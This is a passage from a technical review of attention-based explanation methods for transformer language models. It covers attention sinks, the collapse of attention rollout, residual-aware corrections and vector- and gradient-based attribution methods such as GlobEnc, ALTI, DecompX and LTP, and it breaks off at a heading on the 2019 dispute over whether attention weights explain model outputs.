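In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how the sink arises in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They used 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens, and measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each sample gave to the first position. They left out the first half because tokens near the start have few others to attend to. In layers 4 to 11, the average was 0.563, compared with about 0.034 if attention were spread evenly. Sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last, but even if those four layers gave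 the first position no attention, its average over all 12 would be 0.375.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b_Q$ to every query, so each score includes a term $b_Q \cdot k_j$ that depends only on the position receiving attention. This term is unusually large for position 1 because the first feed-forward block turns that position's encoding into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates, and the key matrices of later layers align these values with $b_Q$. Among 30 tokens with otherwise equal scores, a lead of 3.6 is enough to give the first token 56% of the weight.

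Ran-Milo and colleagues confirmed this by changing parts of the model while it ran:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove $b_Q$ in every layer | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the large coordinates | 0.367 |
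| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |

Deleting the word at position 1 made almost no difference, so GPT-2's sink depends on the position, not the word. The first word of a review would therefore get a high attention score whether it was "Terrible" or "Wonderful". Other models produce sinks without some of these components. Many have no $b_Q$, for example, and some have no position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks in different ways, so a method that removes them from one model may not work on another.

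### What a sink does to the layer average

Take a 32-layer model and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Suppose the last position gives the first token 0.60 of its attention in 28 layers and 0.05 in the other four. The first token's layer average is then

$$\frac{28 \times 0.60 + 4 \times 0.05}{32} = 0.53$$

The other 999 tokens share the remaining 0.47. A word that gets 5% of the attention in every layer, 50 times an even share, still gets less than a tenth of the first token's score. With these weights, the first token ranks first in every explanation, regardless of the prompt or the model's answer.

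A sink can also make two conflicting explanations appear to agree. Suppose one method scores five tokens 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.60, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20. The first token is the sink, and the two methods rank the other four in opposite orders. Yet the r² between them is 0.76, because the shared sink accounts for most of the variation. Spearman's correlation is 0 with the sink and −1 without it. A high r² between attention-based scores is therefore weak evidence of agreement unless the comparison leaves out the sinks.

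### Removing the sink from the scores

The most common fix is to drop the first token and rescale the other scores to sum to 1. In the example above, this makes the disagreement visible. But the result depends on whether the rescaling comes before or after the averaging. Suppose one head gives the first token 0.95, "film" 0.04 and "not" 0.01, while another gives them 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. Averaging first gives "not" 75% of the weight that remains after the first token is dropped. Rescaling each head first gives "film" 51% and "not" 49%, because the nearly idle head then counts as much as the active one. Averaging first is usually safer, since a head that gives most of its weight to a sink then has little effect on the result.

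Dropping one token also leaves any other sinks in place. In BERT, an average over layers combines the separate peaks at [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. Su and colleagues describe a rule for finding sinks, which flags any token whose total attention from all positions is more than $\tau$ times the average token's:

$$\sum_i A_{ij} > \tau \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_k \sum_i A_{ik}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens. Since every row sums to 1, the average on the right is always 1, and no column can total more than $L$. Their example threshold of $\tau = 1000$ therefore can't flag anything in an input of 1,000 tokens or fewer. A lower threshold could flag tokens that many positions attend to for good reason.

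Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it gets far more attention than its contribution warrants. Applying this definition requires knowing how much the token contributes, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. Razzhigaev and colleagues' results suggest that commas may store context, so dropping a comma could remove evidence. If the prompt has no start token, dropping the first position removes a real word.

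Another repair corrects for how many positions can attend to each token. In a decoder, more positions can attend to early tokens, so scores that add up the columns of the attention map favor those tokens. With five tokens and even attention, the first token receives $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28$ and the last receives 0.20. Dividing by the number of positions that can attend to each token gives 0.46 and 0.20, so the first token still scores more than twice as high. This gap remains because early positions split their attention among fewer tokens. Dividing each token's total by the total expected under even attention removes it.

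Neither version of the correction removes a learned sink, which receives far more attention than an even spread would give it. The correction also doesn't affect a layer average read from the last row, because the last position can attend to every token in every layer. Rollout would need a different baseline, since its scores also depend on the rows of earlier positions in lower layers.

### Why long products lose detail

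Each row of a product of attention maps is a weighted average of rows from the layers below, so the rows become more alike with each layer. Suppose an encoder has two tokens, and in every layer the equal mix of attention and residual connection has the rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.85). After one layer, each position consists mostly of its own token. After 20 layers, the rows of the rollout are (0.753, 0.247) and (0.741, 0.259), so both positions appear to draw on the two tokens in almost the same proportions.

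Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard quantity from the theory of Markov chains. For a matrix $R$ whose rows sum to 1, it is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

A value of 0 means that all rows are identical, and 1 means that some pair of rows puts its weight on entirely different tokens. The coefficient of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their coefficients. In the two-token example, the coefficient is 0.8 for one layer and $0.8^{20} = 0.012$ for 20 layers.

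Biccari and colleagues prove that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row $v$. For $d$ tokens,

$$\sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \le \frac{2(d-1)}{d}\,\kappa(R)$$

for every position $i$. The rollout then gives nearly the same explanation for every position. If one used it to explain the 10th and the 200th word of a response, the scores for the prompt would barely differ, even if the two words depended on different parts of it.

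They measured the coefficient in transformers trained to predict a person's age from 72 variables, mostly from blood tests, with each variable as one token. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, shows what the coefficient would be if all rows of each layer's attention map were identical. In that case, the half-and-half mix would halve the differences between rows at every layer.

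| Layers | Measured coefficient | $0.5^L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The measured values stay within a factor of two of this simple prediction, so the rate of decline mostly reflects the assumption that attention supplies half of each new state. If attention supplied a tenth, identical rows would give 0.12 after 20 layers instead of about 0.000001. The models showed no comparable loss, accounting for about 69% of the variation in age with either 3 or 20 layers.

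These were not language models. Biccari and colleagues also averaged the rollout over the test set before computing the coefficient, so the rows for a single input may differ more. The bound on products doesn't guarantee that the coefficient shrinks to zero, because the coefficients of individual layers could approach 1.

Identical rows can still contain information. In the trained models, the shared row differed from an even spread by a total of 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.018 in untrained models. On average, the trained models' row shared three to five of its top six variables with a gradient-based method, but the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. A collapsed rollout might therefore identify a few variables that matter in general, but it can't show what a particular position depended on.

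### Collapse onto the first token

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a decoder's attention maps are multiplied without a residual connection, all the weight in the shared row goes to the first token as the number of layers grows.

They assume that the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds. The attention scores are then bounded too, and since softmax never returns exactly zero, every position gives at least some minimum weight $\varepsilon$ to each position it can attend to. The rest of the argument follows one token, $j$, through the layers:

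1. Positions before $j$ can't attend to it, so they never hold any of it.
2. Position $j$ and all later ones give at least $\varepsilon$ to each of the $j-1$ positions before $j$, or at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ in total.
3. That part of their attention brings in none of token $j$. The largest share of token $j$ at any position therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $1-(j-1)\varepsilon$ in each layer.

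After $t$ layers, the share of token $j$ at position $i$ is at most

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le \big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t$$

This tends to zero for every token except the first. Since each row sums to 1, the first token's weight tends to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 32 layers, the second token can have at most 72% of the weight, the 11th at most 3.4%, and the 51st less than a billionth.

The collapse doesn't require a sink, because the proof holds whichever token a head prefers, as long as the others get some weight. Sinks speed it up, however. If every position gave 0.56 of its attention to the first token in each layer, the other tokens together would keep less than 0.03% of the weight after multiplying the maps of ten layers. The layer average can't collapse in this way because it never multiplies maps, but it still includes the sinks.

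Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If all tokens can attend to a whole prefix, the weight ends up on the prefix as a group. Position methods that favour nearby tokens, such as ALiBi, counteract the drift of weight toward the start of the sequence. ALiBi lowers an attention score by $m$ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues estimate that the combined weight after $t$ layers is then largest about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With $m = 0.5$, that is 18 tokens back after 12 layers and 49 after 32.

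The bias also affected the accuracy of small networks. Wu and colleagues trained attention-only networks to retrieve a label from a list of eight labelled items, with the relevant item equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Adding layers increased the networks' accuracy on items near the start relative to later ones. So at least in this setting, the drift to the front was not just a product of how rollout computes scores.

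### How the residual connection limits the collapse

Real language models don't rely on the first token alone. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain why by adding the residual connection to the proof and letting the mixing weight $\lambda$ vary by layer. The matrix for layer $t$ is then

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

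Token $j$ now shrinks by a factor of at least $1-(j-1)\varepsilon\lambda_t$ in each layer, so its share after $T$ layers is at most

$$\exp\Big(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\Big)$$

If the sum of the $\lambda$ values grows without limit, the rollout collapses onto the first token. If the sum stays finite and no layer removes all of a position's own content, every position keeps some of its own token at any depth.

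If $\lambda_t = 1/t^2$, the sum of $\lambda_t$ over layers approaches 1.64 and the rollout doesn't collapse. If $\lambda_t = 1/t$, the sum grows without limit, so the rollout collapses even though attention's share tends to zero. Any fixed positive $\lambda$ also leads to collapse, so the half-and-half mix in standard rollout only delays it.

A real model has a finite number of layers, so the sum is always finite and the theorem alone doesn't show whether the model's rollout is close to collapse. The useful quantity in practice is the size of the sum, which is also the average number of attention steps on a route through rollout. For token 26 in a 32-layer model with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a sum of 16 and a bound of 0.03% on the token's share. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the sum is 3.2 and the bound is 20%.

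#### Estimating λ

An early version of the paper compared the length of the attention output $a$ with that of the existing state $r$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert + \lVert a\rVert}$$

By this measure, attention's share fell with depth in most models. The current version uses attention's Shapley value in a game with $r$ and $a$ as the players and the length of their sum as the total value:

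$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert r+a\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert r\rVert}{2\,\lVert r+a\rVert}$$

The Shapley version accounts for direction. If $r$ has length 10 and $a$ has length 3, the simpler formula gives 0.23 whatever their directions. The Shapley version gives 0.23 if the vectors point the same way, 0.16 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

#### Predicted and measured influence by position

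Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their rollout on all 30 combinations of ten models and three text collections. For inputs of 256 tokens, they predicted each position's average influence on the next token and compared it with the average length of the gradient at that position. They measured the distance between the two profiles by how far weight has to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the input length.

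| Rollout | Mean distance over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Attention only ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.62 |
| Half-and-half ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.60 |
| Estimated $\lambda$ for each layer | 0.09 |

Weight had to move by more than 150 positions on average with the half-and-half mix, and by fewer than 25 with estimated $\lambda$. The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the input than in the middle. The causal mask gives early tokens more influence, while the residual connection gives recent tokens more influence by keeping information at its current position. A correction that makes all positions count equally would therefore hide a real pattern in many models.

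The improvement also held when they measured influence by setting one embedding at a time to zero, with a mean distance of 0.63 for the half-and-half mix and 0.10 for estimated $\lambda$. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, estimated $\lambda$ still did better in all ten models, though only slightly in BLOOM-7B (0.14 against 0.15).

In another test, they multiplied the attention outputs of six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how influence would shift at the start and end of the input. All 24 predictions had the right direction. However, the measured changes were generally smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

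The method used to estimate $\lambda$ matters considerably. On one of the text collections, the mean distance was 0.24 with the simpler formula and 0.10 with the Shapley version. The simpler formula did better in three of the five ALiBi models but much worse in all five models that use RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys.

These results describe average influence by position and don't show that rollout can explain a single decision. For the ALiBi models, the predictions use attention maps built only from distance, so position 100 gets the same score whether it holds a comma or the answer to a question. For the RoPE models, Herasimchyk and colleagues used maps of how much each position adds to the attention output, then averaged them over many texts. The fall from 0.60 to 0.09 is good evidence that a fixed half-and-half mix misrepresents how deep models use positions.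 This test can't show whether estimated $\lambda$ also helps to find the word that decided one answer.

### Architectures that change the picture

Newer designs try to remove the need for sinks. Su and colleagues describe gated attention, in which the model uses the input to compute how much of the attention output to let through, so a head can contribute nothing without putting its weight on the first token. The attention maps may look cleaner, but a layer average that ignores the gates can still mislead. For example, if a head gives "not" a weight of 0.8 but its gate is 0.01, the head has almost no effect, yet the average counts the 0.8 in full.

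Other designs modify the softmax so that weights need not sum to 1, or replace it. Wu and colleagues cite findings that sinks weaken when the model uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. ReLU also breaks their proof's assumption that every visible position receives some weight. If a row sums to less than 1, a low total can show that little was relevant to that head, and rescaling each map before averaging would discard that information. In rollout, the lost weight compounds across layers. If every attention row summed to 0.4, the rows of the half-and-half mix would sum to 0.7, and only about 0.001% of the weight would remain after 32 layers.

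Rollout uses the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. That matrix no longer describes what passes from one layer to the next if a model scales the old state before adding to it, or carries several copies of the state and mixes them between layers. Rollout would then need a different matrix for the residual connection, and $\lambda$ would have to reflect the scaling. The layer average needs no such adjustment because it leaves out the residual connection.

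## Adding value vectors, residuals and gradients to the weights

Dropping sinks and estimating $\lambda$ change how much attention a method counts, but a weight of 0.5 on one token still counts the same as a weight of 0.5 on any other. What a head adds to position $i$ from position $j$ is a vector:

$$a_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h) = (hW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $W_V$ is the head's value matrix and $W_O$ is its output projection, which maps the result back to the model's full dimension. The attention weight only scales $f(h_j)$, whose length and direction depend on the hidden state and the two matrices. The residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward block then change how much this vector matters, and later layers determine whether it raises or lowers the score of a particular answer. Averaging or multiplying raw attention weights leaves out all of these effects.

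### Measuring the vector instead of the weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring token $j$ by the length of the vector it supplies, $\lVert a_{ij} f(h_j) \rVert$. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.8 and "not" a weight of 0.2. If their transformed vectors $f(h_j)$ have lengths 0.5 and 5, the comma contributes a vector of length 0.4 and "not" contributes one of length 1.0, which is two and a half times as long despite having a quarter of the weight.

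For most tokens in BERT-base, the correction is smaller. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their mean, although in one head in layer 2 they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The correction matters most for special tokens. The rank correlation between a token's weight and its vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. Heads tended to give [SEP] high weights when its vector was short, so it added little to their output. These lengths suggest that most heads hardly use [SEP], even if Pascual and colleagues are right that it stores general context.

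BERT also reduces the influence of common words in a way that attention weights don't show. The rarer a word was, the longer its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.75. For attention weights, the correlation with rarity was only 0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their scores on a German-to-English translation model, using human judgements of which German word matches each English one. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest vector gave 25.0%. The mean of the individual layers' error rates (not the error rate of an averaged map) was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with lengths. Using vector lengths reduced the error in both cases, but by much less than choosing the best layer did.

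These figures come from matching attention with the English word the model was reading. In that setup, the layer with the longest vectors on average was also the best one. When attention was matched with the word the model was about to write, the layer with the longest vectors had an error rate of 83.0%, so long vectors are not a reliable sign of a useful layer.

### Carrying vector lengths through the layers

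*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended these scores to a whole encoder. It starts with each token's contribution to the attention output, adds the residual connection and applies both of the layer's normalisations, but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward block. The lengths of the resulting vectors form one map per layer, and GlobEnc multiplies these maps together as rollout does. It doesn't need rollout's half-and-half mix because the maps already include the residual connection.

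They compared the scores with gradient × input on versions of BERT-base trained to classify sentiment (SST-2), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detect hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the mean rank correlations.

| Maps multiplied through the layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, half-and-half mix (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
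| Weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half mix | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Vector lengths and the actual residual connection account for most of the improvement. The fifth row shows that including one more real component can make an explanation much worse. The first normalisation has extreme weights in a few coordinates, and the second tends to have opposite ones there, so Modarressi and colleagues suspect that a calculation must include both for the effects to cancel. Combining layers also helped on SST-2, where the product over all layers had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the last layer's map alone.

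A high correlation with gradient × input is limited evidence that an explanation is faithful, and anyone who trusts gradient × input can compute it directly with one backward pass. GlobEnc took 5 seconds on 256 examples, while a gradient-based method took about two hours. But the gradient-based method computed gradients between all pairs of hidden states in neighbouring layers, which isn't needed to explain a single output.

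ALTI, the method that Ferrando and colleagues proposed in their paper on contextual mixing, also takes direction into account. It starts from the split of the attention block's output $y_i$ that Kobayashi and colleagues used to measure mixing, with one vector $T_i(h_j)$ per token. It then scores each token by how close its vector is to the whole output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(h_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(h_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

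The subscript 1 means that distances are sums of absolute differences, which gives a few very large coordinates less influence than the usual squared distance would. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −2), which sum to (5, 1). The second and third vectors have the same length, so a score based on length gives the tokens 41%, 29% and 29%. Their distances from the output are 2, 5 and 7, and the output's size is 6, so ALTI gives them 80%, 20% and 0%. The third token gets 0% because its larger coordinate, −2, has the opposite sign from the output's second coordinate, although the token does add 1 to the first coordinate.

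ALTI multiplies the resulting maps through the layers, again without a half-and-half mix. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average fall when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better. The table gives both for BERT, comprehensiveness first.

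| Method | SST-2 | IMDb film reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. ALTI did best on all three tasks. GlobEnc did much better than rollout but mostly worse than gradient × input, which GlobEnc's own test used as the reference.

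Most of ALTI's advantage came from comparing each vector with the output. When Ferrando and colleagues used vector lengths instead and kept ordinary squared distance as the common measure, comprehensiveness on SST-2 fell from 0.300 to 0.134. They also found that adding the second normalisation made almost no difference, whereas GlobEnc depends on it. This is probably because a few extreme coordinates can dominate a vector's length but distort the result less when the method compares that vector with an output containing the same coordinates.

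### Following vectors through the feed-forward blocks

GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each vector to one number before moving to the next layer. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of (3, 0) from "film" and (0, 1) from "not", and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. Measured by length, "film" supplies 75% of the state, and multiplying the maps across layers carries that share upwards, even though everything the next layer uses comes from "not".

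Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this loss by keeping the vectors. Each hidden state remains a sum of one vector per input token, and every later operation acts on each of these vectors. Matrix multiplication and the residual connection preserve the sum exactly. The difficulty is the feed-forward block, whose activation function $g$ isn't linear, so $g(s_1 + s_2)$ generally differs from $g(s_1) + g(s_2)$. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the actual output:

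$$s_k \;\mapsto\; s_k \cdot \frac{g(s)}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_k s_k$$

The parts still sum to $g(s)$. DecompX also divides the model's learned constants among the tokens, then sends the final [CLS] vectors through the classifier. Each token gets a signed score for every class, and each class's scores sum to its logit. In the paper's deletion-based tests, DecompX consistently beat GlobEnc, ALTI and gradient-based methods.

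Scores that sum exactly to the logit can still misrepresent what a token does. Suppose "film" contributes 3 to a neuron and "not" contributes −4. With ReLU, the total of −1 gives an output of 0, so both tokens score 0 for that neuron. Without "not", the output would be 3. The straight-line rule gives "not" no credit for switching the neuron off, which is a serious omission for negation.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients to divide the activation instead. For a sum of inputs and a baseline of zero, this gives

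$$s_k \int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\, d\alpha = s_k \cdot \frac{g(s) - g(0)}{s}$$

which is the DecompX rule, since $g(0) = 0$. The two papers therefore agree on how to divide the activation, even though they derive it differently.

The 2024 paper measures how much each component changes a single layer's map as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after that component. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, but the following residual connection and normalisation cancelled much of this change. In most layers, the vector on the residual connection was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. The feed-forward network's effect was also concentrated in a few coordinates that normalisation shrinks. Leaving out 1% of the coordinates reduced the change to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

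This may explain why ALTI works well without feed-forward blocks. But Kobayashi and colleagues looked at one layer at a time and didn't test explanations of a model's answers. Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers and showed that later layers can amplify a small change, so a minor effect on one layer's map could still determine the model's answer.

### Making the map specific to one answer

Lengths and distances measure how much a token contributes to a hidden state, regardless of which answer it supports. Gradients can add this information. If $y$ is the score of the answer to explain and $o_i$ is a head's output at position $i$, then

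$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot \big(a_{ij} f(h_j)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the vector from Kobayashi and colleagues' 2020 method, measured along the direction that raises the answer's score. In the comma example, suppose the slope is 0.1 with respect to the comma's weight and 2.0 with respect to the weight of "not". Multiplying each slope by its weight gives scores of 0.08 and 0.40. For an answer with the opposite slopes, both scores would be negative.

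Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiply the gradient by a second quantity, called relevance, instead of by the attention weight. The calculation assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and passes it backwards, dividing it at each operation according to how much each input contributed. Simple division can fail at a residual connection. If the two inputs are 101 and −100, their sum is 1 and their shares of it are 101 and −100, so the method rescales the shares to keep them bounded. The map for layer $l$ is then

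$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot R^{(l,h)}\big)^+$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching cells and $+$ sets negative values to zero. The method multiplies these maps through the layers and reads off the [CLS] row. Because it removes negative values, it can show which tokens support an answer but not which ones count against it.

Chefer and colleagues argue that averaging attention over layers would blur the signal, but they don't test the average. Their main tests used ViT-base, a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens, on 50,000 images. They first removed pixels from highest-scoring to lowest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and attention from the last layer 24.0. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, where higher is better, their method scored 54.2, rollout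 53.1 and last-layer attention 45.6. Their method beat rollout by about 3 points on the first test and 1 on the second.

Most of this gain didn't depend on combining layers. With only the last layer's gradient and relevance, the method still scored 18.0 on the first test, better than rollout through all the layers. The text test compared each method's scores with passages that people had marked as reasons for a film review's rating. This method did best, but agreement with people's choices measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

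The product may also behave much like an average over layers. Because $I$ is added at full strength, the balance between direct and indirect routes depends on the size of the weighted maps. If their entries are small, products of two or more maps are close to zero, and the full product is approximately $I + \sum_l (\bar A^{(l)} - I)$. This is a sum over layers, weighted by gradients and relevance instead of equally.

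*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) presents TokenTM, a method that combines gradients with information about the vectors. It multiplies each attention weight by two factors, one for how much the value and output matrices lengthen or shorten the token's vector and one for how closely the new direction matches the old one. It treats a feed-forward block as an attention layer in which each token attends only to itself. TokenTM outperformed earlier methods for vision transformers in tests of segmentation and pixel removal. But a token whose vector changes direction sharply gets a lower score, even if the new direction determines the answer.

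*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which combines gradient and attention scores for each token a language model generates. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes two other approaches. AttnLRP extends the backward division of relevance to attention and can score hidden states as well as input tokens. Information Flow Routes represents a prediction as a graph of token states and model components, and follows the routes through it.

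### Propagating a target through large decoders

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP) starts with the output-matrix vector for the chosen next token, the direction that raises that token's logit. It carries this vector backwards through the layers, adding each block's effect to the copy on the residual connection. At the input, it takes the dot product with each input embedding to give every token a signed score.

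In each attention head, LTP follows the value vectors as the earlier methods do, but it also follows the queries and keys, because a token can matter by changing where the model attends. If $u_j$ is the effect of position $j$'s value vector on the logit, and $\bar u_i$ is the head's weighted average of these effects, raising the attention score for position $j$ changes the logit at the rate

$$\delta_{ij} = a_{ij}(u_j - \bar u_i)$$

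Suppose the comma has an attention weight of 0.8 and an effect of 0.1 on the answer's score, while "not" has a weight of 0.2 and an effect of 2.0. The weighted average effect is 0.48. Raising a token's attention score before the softmax changes the answer's score at a rate of 0.30 for "not" and −0.30 for the comma. The comma's rate is negative because more attention to it takes weight from "not", even though the comma's own vector slightly favours the answer.

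LTP gives half the credit to the value path and a quarter each to queries and keys. It also follows both paths through the gated feed-forward blocks of modern models, using the same straight-line rule as DecompX for the activation. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, following only the value path in attention lowered its score from 38.3 to 28.4, and following only queries and keys lowered it to 6.8. Attention weights therefore leave out useful information about the queries and keys that produced them, but the value vectors matter more.

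The main test replaces token embeddings with zeros. One curve shows the probability of the correct next token as the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed out, and another shows it when only those tokens are kept. Each method's score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. DePass, another method in the comparison, carries separate vectors forward through the model, much as DecompX does.

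| Model and task | Random | Rollout | Layer average | DePass | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 8.6 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reading questions | 1.8 | 28.9 | 72.4 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 1.5 | 7.1 | 11.5 | −15.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | −1.2 | −27.8 | 31.9 | −12.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 8.1 | −3.5 | 12.9 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
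| Mistral-7B, facts | 6.7 | 0.7 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, facts | 9.8 | −8.3 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 31.0 |

LTP did better in most comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. It did worse than the layer average on film reviews in Llama-2 and worse than DePass on facts in Qwen3. On reading questions in Llama-3.1, its lead over the layer average was small and came entirely from keeping its top tokens, since removing the layer average's top tokens hurt the answer slightly more than removing LTP's.

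Methods that use more detail about the model didn't always explain its decisions better. DePass follows vectors through every layer, yet on film reviews it did worse than choosing tokens at random in both Llama models. Information Flow Routes and rollout both did worse than random on facts in all five models in the table. So ALTI's strong results on encoders aren't enough to assume that similar methods will work on large decoders.

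LTP explains a logit, not a probability, so a word that makes the correct answer more likely only by lowering the logits of other answers gets no credit. The method also holds much of the model's computation fixed, so it may miss effects that depend on several tokens together. Its scores don't sum exactly to the logit, but they came closer than gradient × input, with an error of 0.73 against 1.01 on a normalised scale.

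### Computation and access

| Method | Computation | Access beyond attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer average, rollout | One forward pass | None |
| GlobEnc, ALTI | One forward pass, plus a contribution for each pair of positions | Hidden states, value and output matrices, normalisation |
| DecompX | A forward pass that carries one vector per input token at each position | All parameters and activations |
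| Chefer and colleagues | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients and a relevance rule for each operation |
| LTP | One forward and one backward pass | Stored activations and modified backward rules |

A single forward pass can still take a lot of memory. An input of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs of positions. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, storing a contribution vector for every pair takes about 4 billion numbers per layer, which is 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A decoder needs about half as much. ALTI can process a few positions at a time and keep only their scores. DecompX has to carry the vectors into the next layer and run each one through the feed-forward block, which then processes up to a million vectors instead of the usual 1,000.

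Backward methods avoid this by carrying one vector per position for the chosen answer. On the reading questions with Llama-3.1-8B, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452. Activation patching, which reruns the model with one component changed at a time, took 5,371. LTP used 17.5 gigabytes of memory at its peak, slightly more than the other two. Explaining a different answer requires another backward pass, whereas GlobEnc and ALTI give the same scores for every answer.

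Standard software provides attention weights and ordinary gradients for most open models, but the other methods need code that matches the architecture. GlobEnc assumes that normalisation follows each block, as in BERT, so its calculation doesn't apply directly to Llama, which normalises before each block. The LTP rules for gated feed-forward blocks had to be adapted for GPT-2 Large, which has no gates. None of these methods works on a model available only through a service that returns text, because such a service provides neither hidden states nor gradients.

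## Do layer-averaged maps predict what happens when tokens are removed?

Researchers began combining attention weights with value vectors and gradients partly because they doubted that the weights alone could explain a model's output. In 2019, three papers on small text classifiers started a public dispute about this. Most of their evidence came from models with a single attention layer, so it has little bearing on averaging over layers. More recent studies have compared layer-averaged attention in large language models with the effects of deleting words and sentences.

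### The dispute of 2019

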